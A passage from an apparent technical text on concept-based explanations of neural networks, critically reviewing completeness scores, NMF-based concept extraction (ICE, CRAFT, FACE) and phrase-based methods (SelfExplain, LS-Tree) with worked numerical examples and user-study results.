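The number of subsets doubles with each added concept. Four concepts have 16 subsets, and the 53 concepts in the animal experiment below have about 9 quadrillion. Yeh and colleagues therefore estimate the values by regression. They also compute separate values for each class, using only validation data with that label.

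### Synthetic images with known concepts

Yeh and colleagues first tested the method on images where they knew which concepts determined the labels. Each image contained up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours and positions. The network had to predict 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one label was the XOR of shapes 2 and 3. Trained on 48,000 images, the network reached 99.9% accuracy on 12,000 others.

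Each of five extraction methods then produced five concepts. PCA and k-means used patch activations. Yeh and colleagues ran ACE both in its usual form, with superpixels, and with patches. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten patches nearest to each concept and chose which of the 15 shapes the patches shared. Each student judged two methods, so each method had eight judges. Yeh and colleagues also measured automatically how accurately the concept vectors predicted whether each of the five relevant shapes was in an image.

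| Method | Relevant shapes identified, out of 5 | Answers agreeing with the most common one, out of 5 | Automatic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE with superpixels | 2.75 | 4.75 | – |
| ACE with patches | 3.00 | 4.63 | 0.74 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.86 |
| PCA | 3.88 | 4.38 | 0.88 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.98 |

Students agreed almost perfectly about ACE's concepts, but on average they identified only about three of the five relevant shapes from them. So agreement among people is a poor guide to whether a set of concepts contains everything required to reproduce the model's predictions. The competing methods returned the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept, or picked shapes irrelevant to the labels.

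The test suited the new method, however. The method searched for exactly as many concepts as there were relevant shapes, a number the analyst doesn't know in advance for an ordinary dataset. Five of the 15 labels also involved XOR, which puts ACE's TCAV scores at a disadvantage.

### Animal photographs and film reviews

The second experiment used an Inception-V3 network that identified 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy. Yeh and colleagues searched for 70 concepts and removed near-duplicates, which left 53. These concepts apply to all classes, unlike ACE's. Grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and an oval head with large round eyes was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. The concepts had higher completeness than those found by the other methods, and much higher completeness than those found by the same search without the prediction term.

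Comparing the methods on completeness is partly circular, because only the new method was trained for it. The revised paper therefore includes a test with people, which a NeurIPS reviewer had requested. Yeh and colleagues showed ten participants four images of a concept and asked which of three further images belonged with them. Participants were right 73% of the time for the new method, 60% for k-means and 27% for PCA, while guessing would give 33%. But the test covered only three concepts per method, which gave 30 answers for each, and the new method led k-means by only 22 correct answers to 18.

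For text, Yeh and colleagues took a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, and used runs of ten words as parts. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Since guessing is right half the time, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. Among the phrases nearest to each concept, the typical words were:

- "worst" and "awful" for concept 1, with a ConceptSHAP value of 0.280
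- "not", "even" and "doesn't" for concept 2, with 0.306
- "like", "love" and "good" for concept 3, with 0.174
- "excellent" and "perfectly" for concept 4, with 0.141

These values sum to 0.90, although they should sum to 0.97. The regression estimate may account for the difference.

Yeh and colleagues also appended five phrases from one concept to every test review. The average score, where 1 is positive, was originally 0.516. It fell to 0.103 with concept 1 and 0.364 with concept 2, and rose to 0.594 with concept 3 and 0.678 with concept 4. Adding five random sentences as a control left it at 0.498. The phrases therefore move the prediction in the expected direction, as they should for any competent review classifier.

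Concept 1 moved the score much further than concept 2 but has a lower ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suspect that concept 2 helps detect mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. A ConceptSHAP value therefore does not show how strongly a concept pushes a prediction, or even in which direction.

### How much a high completeness score proves

A reader of an explanation sees a name such as "grass" and a few sample patches, but the function $g$ receives a number for each concept in each part of the image, or 245 numbers for five concepts and 49 parts. Because $g$ can use their exact values and positions, it may recover a prediction from information that no reader would connect with grass.

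In an extreme case, even arbitrary directions are complete. Suppose a layer has only two numbers and we skip the threshold and the scaling. The activation (3, 1) has an inner product of 3 with the direction (0.8, 0.6) and of 1 with (0.6, −0.8). From these two values, $g$ can recover the activation exactly, as 3 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (0.6, −0.8) = (3, 1). Any two directions that are not parallel would also work, whether or not they mean anything to a person. Real layers have many more numbers than there are concepts, but a completeness score is still hard to interpret without the score of the same number of random directions for comparison.

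*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) reports such a check on a network that sorts photographs into 101 classes. Kumar and Ahuja used the network's own final-layer weights for each class as ideal concepts and random vectors as worthless ones. They then trained a recovery network like that of Yeh and colleagues. Its top class matched the original network's 97.6% of the time with the random vectors, but only 9% with the ideal concepts. When they trained it with a different loss, the top classes matched about 6% of the time for both.

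The 97.6% result confirms that a flexible $g$ can extract predictions from meaningless directions. The 9% is probably a failure of training, because the definition calls for the best possible $g$, and a suitable linear $g$ would recover the predictions from the ideal vectors exactly. In practice, then, the estimate can be far too low, and it can also make meaningless directions look good. Kumar and Ahuja's version gave the recovery network the concepts of one class at a time, whereas Yeh and colleagues give it the concepts of all classes together, so the percentages may not apply to the original method.

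Kumar and Ahuja propose a simple weighted sum instead. They multiply each concept's value by its importance, add the results to get a class score, and compare the scores for all classes with the network's original scores. They argue that the step from concepts to prediction should be simple because it represents the reasoning a reader has to do. With five concepts per class from Yeh and colleagues' method, the sum picked the same top class as the network only 6.3% of the time.

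That result shows that a reader can't reach the prediction by adding up the concepts, weighted by importance. The concepts may still contain the necessary information, since ConceptSHAP values are shares of completeness and Yeh and colleagues never meant them as weights in a sum. A weighted sum would also fail on the XOR model, even with all three concepts. Kumar and Ahuja limit their measure to the final layer, where the network computes a weighted sum.

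Concept bottleneck models, which are self-explaining, have a similar problem called leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself. In experiments in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), leakage under some training settings kept accuracy about the same when the set of concepts was incomplete, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that concepts were missing.

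Finally, a complete set may contain concepts that nobody understands. Yeh and colleagues describe concept 3 in the film reviews as mostly positive, and write that it seems to be about the plot, without direct praise or criticism of the film. But one of the phrases nearest to it is "male because marie has a crush on her attractive", and it is hard to see why that should count in a film's favour. For the animal images, they displayed the most important concepts only if the nearest patches were close enough to the concept vector, so readers may not see every concept included in the completeness score. They acknowledge that if completeness is high but the concepts are incoherent, the model may be relying on something that is hard to explain to people.

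## Factoring a network's activations into concepts

ACE's clustering assigns each image segment to only one concept. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) instead treats an activation as a weighted sum of concepts. Two post-hoc methods for image classifiers, ICE and CRAFT, use NMF in place of clustering. An analyst can also reconstruct an activation from their concepts and run the rest of the network on it to see how much the prediction changes.

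### Activations as sums of concepts

Suppose an analyst records the activations of $n$ image parts, each a list of $p$ numbers, and stacks them in a table $A$ with $n$ rows. NMF looks for two smaller tables without negative entries whose product is as close as possible to $A$:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - U W^{\top}\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Each of the $r$ columns of $W$ is a concept, a direction in activation space. Each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept one image part contains. The analyst chooses $r$, which is much smaller than $n$ or $p$.

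If a layer has three numbers and the concepts are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the activation (2, 1, 3) is 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1). With output weights (1, −1, 2), one unit of the first concept adds 1 + 2 = 3 to the class score, and one unit of the second adds −1 + 2 = 1. The concepts therefore contribute 6 and 1, for a score of 7. If k-means had the same two vectors as its centres, it would assign the activation to the nearer one, (1, 0, 1), whose score is only 3.

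Excluding negative numbers suits networks whose layers replace every negative value with zero, as many do. It also prevents concepts from cancelling each other, which tends to produce concepts that correspond to parts of an object.

Finding the best pair of tables exactly is too hard at this scale. But when one table is fixed, finding the other is much easier, and any local optimum is also the best solution for that table. Algorithms therefore update the two tables in turn until the error stops falling, and may not find the best pair.

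### ICE: every position in the image as a row

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues introduced ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, the source of the matching task in the HU-MCD study. ICE needs no segmentation. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces an activation for each of 49 positions in an image, and ICE gives each position in each training image of a class its own row in the table. Each concept then has an amount at every position, and these amounts form a rough map of where the concept occurs. To show what a concept means, ICE displays the images with the highest average amount of it and highlights the areas where it is strong.

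After this layer, ResNet-50 averages the activations over all positions and computes class scores as weighted sums. A concept's contribution to a class score is therefore its average amount multiplied by a weight that is the same for every image, as in the example above. In an earlier layer, the weight would vary from image to image, and ICE would have to average it.

Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity, meaning how closely predictions from reconstructed activations match the original ones. They tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the 200 species in the Caltech-UCSD bird collection, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA had the highest fidelity, NMF was slightly lower, and k-means was worst. The gap between PCA and NMF widened as the number of concepts grew. With at least 30 concepts, a network that used NMF or PCA reconstructions was 2–5% less accurate than the original. Where exact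 explanations matter, Zhang and colleagues suggest deploying this approximate network, since the explanation fits it perfectly, but this replaces the original model without explaining it exactly.

They also ran the matching task, in which guessing would be right 20% of the time, with 157 participants in nine groups:

| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
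| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was clearly better than PCA in all three settings, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. With about 17 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The k-means groups came from the same positions as the NMF concepts, not from ACE's segments, so the study compares factorisation with clustering but doesn't test ACE as a whole.

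On ImageNet with ResNet-50, participants who saw PCA concepts were as confident as those who saw NMF concepts (78% in both groups) but were right half as often. Asking people whether they understand an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

### CRAFT: from predictions to concepts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) starts from the images that the model assigns to a class, whatever their true labels, so that the explanations also cover the model's mistakes. In one example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and the ski pants people wear when they shovel snow.

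CRAFT cuts random rectangular crops from the images and enlarges them to the network's input size. Many networks are trained on such crops, so CRAFT needs no grey filler. It averages each crop's activations over all positions and factors the resulting table into concepts, using 25 concepts in all the experiments.

Fel, Picard and colleagues argue that ICE, by contrast, treats grass at the top and at the bottom of an image as separate concepts. This criticism seems too strong, because ICE puts all positions in one table and uses the same concept directions for all of them.

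For a new image, CRAFT keeps the concepts fixed and computes only their amounts. It uses non-negative least squares, which finds the non-negative amounts $u$ that minimise $\|a - uW^{\top}\|^2$, where $a$ is the image's activation. For the activation (3, 0, 2) and the two concepts above, ordinary least squares would give 2.67 of the first concept and −0.33 of the second, but a negative amount of a concept has no obvious meaning. Non-negative least squares gives 2.5 and 0, which reconstructs the activation as (2.5, 0, 2.5).

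#### Recursion into earlier layers

The choice of layer affects the concepts. Near the output, a network merges the activations of images from the same class, so distinct concepts can blend into one that nobody can interpret. The analyst then takes the 10% of crops with the largest amounts of that concept, records their activations in an earlier layer, and factors those into sub-concepts. The analyst can repeat the process, but has to decide which concepts are unclear enough to need it.

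#### Importance from random changes

CRAFT measures importance by varying the amounts of the concepts at random. It multiplies each amount by a random number between 0 and 1, reconstructs the activation, and runs the remaining layers to get a class score $Y$. If $M_i$ is the multiplier for concept $i$ and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the others, the total Sobol index is

$$S_i^{T} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathbb{V}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathbb{V}(Y)} .$$

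The numerator is the average variance of the score when only concept $i$ varies, and the denominator is the variance when all concepts vary. In the example with contributions of 6 and 1, the score is $6M_1 + M_2$. Each multiplier has a variance of 1/12, so the total variance is (36 + 1)/12. The indices are 36/37 = 0.97 and 1/37 = 0.03. The first concept contributes six times as much as the second, but its index is 36 times as large because variance is proportional to the square of the contribution.

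The index also covers interactions. If the score were $M_1 \times M_2$, each concept would have a total index of 4/7, because each index includes the variance from their interaction. Total indices can therefore sum to more than 1. A concept that lowers the score by 6 has the same index as one that raises it by 6, so the index does not show whether a concept counts for or against the class.

Fel, Picard and colleagues chose the Sobol measure because TCAV relies on gradients, which become noisier further from the output. They ranked concepts with both measures, then removed or added them in that order and recorded the class score. In tests on 100,000 ImageNet images, repeated with five random seeds, the score changed faster with the Sobol ranking. It also did so when they replaced NMF with PCA and two other factorisations. They removed a concept by setting its amount to zero, which avoided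 having to fill a hole in the image, but the resulting activation might not be one that any real image would produce.

In the layer just before the output, simpler measures are enough. Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that four of them, including the contribution used in the worked example, give the best possible order for these removal and insertion tests. Sobol indices are not among the four. If two concepts contribute 6 and −8, Sobol indices rank the second one higher. Removing it first would raise the score, but a ranking does better on the removal test when the score falls. The proven result is to be expected, since removing the largest terms of a sum lowers the total fastest.

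#### Maps that locate a concept

Because CRAFT averages over positions, the amounts don't indicate where in the image a concept is. CRAFT therefore computes how changing each pixel would affect the amount of each concept, and draws a heatmap for each concept. The amounts solve an optimisation problem and have no simple formula to differentiate, so CRAFT uses the implicit function theorem to get the derivatives from equations the solution must satisfy. Another way to locate a concept is to cover parts of the image and solve for the amounts again. For "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

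### Whether CRAFT's concepts helped people

Fel, Picard and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations while studying. One scenario used a husky and wolf classifier with a bias for participants to discover. Another used images from fossil-leaf research that are hard for non-experts, and a third used a model that distinguished kit foxes from red foxes and failed in complex ways. Each concept method had 22 to 32 participants per scenario.

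| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT without concept maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For huskies and wolves, accuracy rose from 62% without explanations to 94% with CRAFT. The concept maps accounted for a good part of this gain. For leaves, CRAFT beat an ordinary saliency map by 0.02, a difference too small to mean much.

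CRAFT did not help participants in the fox scenario. Those who used it were right 52% of the time, compared with 60% for those without explanations, and guessing would give 50%. None of the heatmap methods beat the 60% baseline either. Concepts may have helped with the huskies because one simple clue accounted for many predictions, but the experiment did not test this.

A separate study tested recursion with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 non-experts. Participants looked for the one crop out of five that came from a different concept of the same class. Experts found it 70% of the time for concepts and 75% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be chance. Non-experts' accuracy rose from 61% to 67%, which was just significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the concept or the sub-concept, both groups chose the sub-concept about three-quarters of the time. Recursion seems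 to make groups modestly more coherent.

Fel, Picard and colleagues also ran CRAFT on a network with random weights. The concepts it found there were mostly groups of similar colours, unlike those from the trained network. So the concepts depend on what the network has learned, whereas a method that only grouped similar pictures might have found similar concepts in both networks.

### Clustering and factorisation as encoding and decoding

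Fel, Boutin and colleagues show that k-means, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders solve the same reconstruction problem under different constraints. All four approximate the table of activations as the product of a table of amounts and a table of concepts. In k-means, each row of amounts has a single 1 and is otherwise 0. PCA requires the concepts to be perpendicular, and NMF forbids negative numbers. A sparse autoencoder, now a common method for language models, computes the amounts with a network and allows only a few to be non-zero.

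They compared the first three on ten ImageNet classes and three networks. These are the results for ResNet-50, where a lower error and a lower instability are better:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of amounts equal to zero | Instability across subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

NMF reconstructs activations almost as well as PCA, but describes each input with fewer concepts and returns more consistent concepts when the data change. The methods ranked in the same order on the other networks. Because PCA captures variation, it can also miss features that appear in every image of a class, such as a dog's head. It can also reconstruct negative activations that the network could never produce. These results support NMF as a compromise, although none of the measures involves people.

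The last layers of ResNet-50 also did best in the comparison, both for extracting concepts and for ranking them. Concept contributions in these layers apply to single images, so they can help explain particular errors. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images, and the model misclassified an orange because of it. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the model was right only 40% of the time.

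### From reconstruction to predictions

Kůr and colleagues use the same idea to relate three kinds of error. An encoder $E$ turns an activation into amounts of concepts, and a decoder $D$ turns the amounts back into an activation. In CRAFT, the encoder is the non-negative least-squares step and the decoder multiplies the amounts by the concepts. Let $\phi$ be the part of the model $f$ that computes the activation and $h$ the remaining layers. Then

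$$\inf_{\eta}\,\mathrm{RMSE}(f,\ \eta \circ E \circ \phi)\ \le\ \mathrm{RMSE}(f,\ h \circ D \circ E \circ \phi)\ \le\ L\cdot \mathrm{RMSE}(\phi,\ D \circ E \circ \phi).$$

RMSE, the root mean squared error, is a typical distance between two outputs over the data, and $\circ$ means that one function follows another. The quantities from left to right are the completeness error, the fidelity error, and the reconstruction error multiplied by a constant $L$.

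The completeness error is the smallest error that any function $\eta$ can achieve given only the amounts. It compares $\eta$'s outputs with the model's, whereas the original completeness score compares accuracies on the true labels. Decoding the amounts and running the remaining layers is one choice of $\eta$, so the completeness error cannot exceed the error of that choice, which gives the first inequality.

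The second depends on how much the remaining layers can magnify an error. Their Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how far the output can move for each unit the activation moves. For a single weighted sum, $L$ is the length of the weight vector. In the earlier example, the activation is (3, 0, 2), the reconstruction is (2.5, 0, 2.5) and the weights are (1, −1, 2). The reconstruction is off by $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.71$, and $L$ is $\sqrt{6} = 2.45$, so the score can be off by at most 1.73. The true score is 7 and the reconstructed score is 7.5, so the actual error is only 0.5.

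The bound was also loose on a real network. Kůr and colleagues applied five extraction methods to ResNet-50 with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth at the last convolutional stage. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output, and some of it cancelled when the network averaged over positions. The first inequality was much tighter. Functions trained to recover the outputs from the concept amounts reduced the error by at most about 9%. This suggests that the decoder lost little of the information in the concepts, though a better function might exist.

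A low reconstruction error guarantees a faithful prediction, but a prediction can also be faithful when the error is high. Analysts can therefore judge the concepts' faithfulness better by measuring fidelity directly, which takes only one extra pass through the remaining layers.

#### When contributions add up

A reader may also want the concepts' contributions to sum to the prediction. When the decoder and the remaining layers are both linear, apart from a constant, the contributions plus that constant equal the reconstructed score exactly. One can then calculate a contribution by adding the concept to an empty activation, removing it from the full one, or multiplying its amount by the gradient, and all three methods give the same answer. In the last example, the contributions are 7.5 and 0, which sum to 7.5 rather than the original score of 7 because the fidelity error remains.

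In earlier layers the three calculations can disagree. Suppose the score is the product of the amounts of two concepts, 2 and 3. Removing either concept lowers the score from 6 to 0, so each gets a contribution of 6 and the total is 12. Adding either concept without the other leaves the score at 0, so each gets a contribution of 0. Neither total matches the score of 6. Kůr and colleagues also bound the error in such cases, but in their tests with a nonlinear decoder the bound was hundreds of times larger than the actual error. Similarly, contributions that sum to a class score do not sum to the probability computed from it.

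#### Why the guarantees say nothing about meaning

Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of concepts must be evaluated separately. Enough arbitrary directions would reduce all three errors to zero, just as arbitrary directions can be complete.

A more specific problem with NMF is that different concepts can fit the same data equally well. Suppose the data are two activations, (2, 1, 3) and (1, 1, 2). The concepts (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) reconstruct both exactly. The first activation uses amounts 2 and 1 of these concepts, and the second uses 1 of each. But we could also use the two activations themselves as concepts, which gives another exact reconstruction with no negative values. The concepts' contributions for the first activation then change from 6 and 1 to 7 and 0. The explanations differ, even though the completeness, fidelity and reconstruction errors are zero in both cases.

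Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT's solutions may not be unique. They report low variance between runs in their removal and insertion tests, but different concepts could produce similar curves. The stability figures for NMF are more direct evidence because they come from comparing the concepts themselves.

### Adding the prediction to the objective

Ordinary NMF penalises reconstruction errors of the same size equally, even though they can affect the network's output differently. With the output weights (1, −1, 2), an error of (1, 1, 0) leaves the score unchanged, while an error of (1, −1, 0) has the same length but changes the score by 2. *FACE* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a penalty to the NMF objective for differences between the network's predictions from the original and reconstructed activations.

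The term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they match. If the original network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reconstruction gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. With this term, the search for concepts can end with a slightly worse reconstruction if its predictions are closer to the original network's.

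Bhusal and colleagues prove that the term limits how far the predictions can drift. They also report that FACE was consistently more faithful than existing methods, and used fewer concepts per input, on the image datasets ImageNet, COCO and CelebA. One would expect a method trained to preserve predictions to be more faithful. The added term makes unfaithful explanations less likely, but it does not favour concepts that people recognise.

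### The number of concepts

In all of these methods, the analyst chooses the number of concepts. For example, the activations (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have scores of 3 and 1 with the weights (1, −1, 2). Two concepts reconstruct both activations exactly. With one concept, the best choice is the direction (1, 1, 2), which reconstructs both as (0.5, 0.5, 1). Both scores are then 2, so the explanation loses the difference between the inputs. A reader might also mistake this mixed direction for a real concept.

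Reconstruction and fidelity improve with more concepts. Kůr and colleagues found this for all five of their methods when they increased the number of concepts from 5 to 50. But readers have more groups to inspect and name, and the concepts may change. Zhang and colleagues point out that PCA keeps its existing directions and adds new ones, whereas NMF computes a new set each time. With NMF, a concept called "wheel" in a set of 10 may therefore have no counterpart in a set of 25.

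Zhang and colleagues propose choosing the number of concepts that achieves a required fidelity. This is less arbitrary, but it can produce more concepts than anyone will read. In their user study, they extracted 10 concepts per class and showed only the five with the largest weights, whereas accuracy came within 2–5% of the original at 30 or more concepts. The explanations that people understood were therefore not the ones with the best fidelity. With CRAFT's recursion, an analyst can instead start with a manageable set and divide only the concepts that are unclear. CRAFT still needs enough images of the class, because a few crops give the factorisation little information for separating concepts.

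## Phrases taken from parse trees

The counterpart of an image segment in a text is a group of neighbouring words. Yeh and colleagues used runs of ten words, which can begin or end in the middle of a phrase. A constituency parser instead uses grammar to group words into phrases, and short phrases into longer ones, until one group covers the whole sentence.

### From a sentence to candidate concepts

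For the review "The jokes in this film are not funny", a standard parse contains seven groups:

- "the jokes in this film are not funny" (sentence)
- "the jokes in this film" (noun phrase)
- "the jokes" (noun phrase)
- "in this film" (prepositional phrase)
- "this film" (noun phrase)
- "are not funny" (verb phrase)
- "funny" (adjective phrase)

The groups form a tree with the words at its tips. Each group is a non-terminal, a node that covers a phrase, and can serve as a candidate concept. Nobody has to annotate the reviews. Linguists drew the trees for the sentences used to train the parser, but one parser works for any dataset in the same language. As with SAM's outlines, the tool's training builds in human judgement about what counts as a unit.

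Grammatical units are not always the units that matter for a prediction. "Not funny" is missing from the list because parsers usually attach "not" to the verb phrase. The list instead contains "are not funny" and "funny", and "funny" alone suggests the opposite of what the reviewer wrote.

### SelfExplain

*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) treats every non-terminal in the parse tree as a concept. It adds two layers to a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and trains all the parts together. This produces a self-explaining model rather than explaining an existing classifier.

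A transformer computes a vector $h_i$ for each word $i$. SelfExplain represents phrase $j$ by the mean of its words' vectors,

$$u_j = \frac{1}{|P_j|} \sum_{i \in P_j} h_i ,$$

where $P_j$ is the set of words in the phrase. If "this" has the vector (0, 2) and "film" has (2, 0), then "this film" has (1, 1). The whole sentence has its own vector $u_S$, which the transformer computes for a special marker in the text. The classifier predicts from this vector alone:

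$$\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_y\, g(u_S) + b_y).$$

Here $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero, $W_y$ and $b_y$ are learned, and softmax turns the class scores into probabilities.

The first added layer scores the phrases of the input. It subtracts the sentence from the phrase, computes class probabilities from the difference, and compares them with the classifier's:

$$t_j = g(u_j) - g(u_S), \qquad s_j = \mathrm{softmax}(W_v\, t_j + b_v), \qquad r_j = \ell_c - s_{j,c} .$$

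The index $c$ stands for the predicted class, and $r_j$ is the relevance of phrase $j$.

The second layer searches a store of all phrases in the training set. It represents each stored phrase by the mean of its words' embeddings, the vectors that words have before the transformer takes context into account. It then returns the 5 or 10 phrases with the highest cosine similarity to the sentence,

$$\cos(u_S, q) = \frac{u_S \cdot q}{\|u_S\|\,\|q\|} .$$

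This measure ignores vector length. For a sentence at (3, 1), a stored phrase at (6, 2) has a similarity of 1, and a phrase at (1, 3) has a similarity of 6/10 = 0.6. For the review "suffers from the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative", the search returned "empty theatres" and "tumble weed". Rajagopal and colleagues call such phrases the most influential in the training data. But the search selects phrases by similarity, which does not show that the prediction would have been different without them.

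During training, both layers also have to predict the correct label, the first from a weighted sum of the $s_j$ and the second from a weighted sum of the retrieved phrases. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_Y + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_G + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_L ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_Y$ is the classifier's own loss, $\mathcal{L}_G$ belongs to the search layer and $\mathcal{L}_L$ to the layer that scores the input's phrases. Both weights were 0.1 in the reported results.

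### Whether the relevance score measures removal

Rajagopal and colleagues describe $t_j$ as the input without the contribution of phrase $j$. On that reading, $r_j$ is how much probability the predicted class would lose without the phrase. But the formula subtracts the sentence from the phrase, when it should do the reverse to match this description.

The order can reverse the ranking. Suppose the two numbers in each vector are the scores for "negative" and "positive", and both $W_y$ and $W_v$ leave them unchanged. The sentence's vector is (3, 1), so the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.88. The vector for "are not funny" is (4, 0), and the vector for "this film" is (1, 1).

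| Phrase | Phrase minus sentence | Relevance | Sentence minus phrase | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "are not funny" | (1, −1) | 0.88 − 0.88 = 0 | (−1, 1) | 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 |
| "this film" | (−2, 0) | 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 | (2, 0) | 0.88 − 0.88 = 0 |

With the formula as printed, the neutral phrase is the relevant one. However, $W_v$ is a separate set of weights, and training can reverse its sign. Training encourages this reversal because the layer has to predict the label from differences in which the sentence's vector is subtracted. The intended reading is therefore possible, but it depends on the learned values of $W_v$.

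Even with the right sign, subtracting a phrase's vector differs from deleting the phrase from the text. The transformer has already mixed information from the whole sentence into each word's vector, so subtracting the vector for "are not funny" also removes some information about the jokes. The loss also doesn't require $s_j$ to match the classifier's output for the shortened text. One published example doesn't fit well with interpreting relevance as the effect of removing a phrase. SelfExplain classified a review as positive that called a film corny and schmaltzy but still heart-warming, and its most relevant phrases included "corny" and "schmaltzy", although removing either word should make the review more positive.

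Rajagopal and colleagues also removed the top-ranked phrases from 50 reviews. The classifier's accuracy fell by about 14%, and the accuracy of people guessing the labels of the shortened reviews fell by 7%. The ranking therefore finds phrases that matter to some extent, but we would need to compare these results with deleting random phrases to know how much of the drop any deletion would cause.

### Accuracy, sufficiency and human ratings

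Across five datasets and two transformers, RoBERTa and XLNet, the added layers lowered accuracy only once, by 0.2 points for XLNet on a question-sorting task. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.1% with RoBERTa and from 93.4% to 94.6% with XLNet. Rajagopal and colleagues measured this on a development set of 872 sentences, so RoBERTa's gain is about three more sentences classified correctly.

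To test whether the explanations were sufficient, they trained a new classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone. An explanation could contain at most two phrases and be at most 20% as long as the text.

| Input to the new classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 |
| Words chosen by gradients | 0.68 |
| Words chosen by attention weights | 0.81 |
| SelfExplain, phrases from the input | 0.84 |
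| SelfExplain, phrases from the training set | 0.93 |

The phrases from the input keep most of the information needed to predict the label, slightly more than words chosen by attention weights, which a transformer uses to combine information from different words. The phrases from the training set predict the label better than the text itself. Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that these phrases help clarify ambiguous inputs. A simpler explanation is that they reveal the model's prediction, since SelfExplain chooses them after processing the full text and training rewards it for choosing phrases that predict the label. A system that returned "great food" for every positive text and "tumble weed" for every negative one would do just as well on this test, even though its explanations would give no information about the text beyond its predicted label.

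Fourteen graduate students in computer science also compared SelfExplain with a saliency method and with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. On 50 reviews, SelfExplain led the baselines by 32% on how adequately the explanation justified the prediction and by 29% on how understandable it was. The students saw both the correct label and the prediction, so they were rating how convincing an explanation looked, and the ICE study showed that such impressions can mislead. Testing whether people can predict the model's output gives better evidence. Three judges improved at this by an average of 22% when they saw the explanations, but the test covered only 16 reviews.

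Some phrases are poor concepts because the parser seems to have made mistakes. From "kind of heart warming", SelfExplain extracted "of heart", apparently because the parser read "kind" as an adjective. "The lack of", a top phrase for the review about the narrative, would not be a group in a standard parse either, since "of" belongs with the words after it. As with ACE's segments, no later step can repair such a phrase. The rankings are also sensitive to small edits. For "it's a very charming and often affecting journey", the top phrases were "often affecting" and "very charming". Without "very" and with "of people" added at the end, the top phrase was "of people".

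### Scoring the phrases of a finished classifier

Only the scoring in SelfExplain needs joint training. An analyst can parse the inputs to any frozen transformer, run the model on them and average the word vectors within each non-terminal. The relevance score isn't available for a frozen model, because SelfExplain trains $W_v$ together with the rest of the model. A post-hoc explanation therefore needs another way to find out which phrases matter.

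Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, find out by running the fixed model on each node of the parse tree, including single words. For a node with the set of words $S$, they replace all other words with blanks. Let $v(S)$ be the log probability of a chosen class for this input, minus its value when every word is blank. LS-Tree then looks for word scores $\psi_i$ that add up to these values as closely as possible:

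$$\min_{\psi} \sum_{S} \Big[v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \psi_i\Big]^2 .$$

The outer sum covers the nodes of the tree. If it covered every combination of words, the solution would be the Banzhaf value, which is related to the Shapley value and averages how much a word adds to each combination of the other words. A tree has far fewer nodes than there are word combinations, so the number of model runs grows only linearly with the length of the text.

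For example, in the two-word review "Not funny", the values for the class "positive" might be −0.5 for "not", 2 for "funny" and −1.5 for both together. No pair of word scores fits all three values. The best scores are −1.5 for "not" and 1 for "funny", which sum to −0.5 instead of −1.5.

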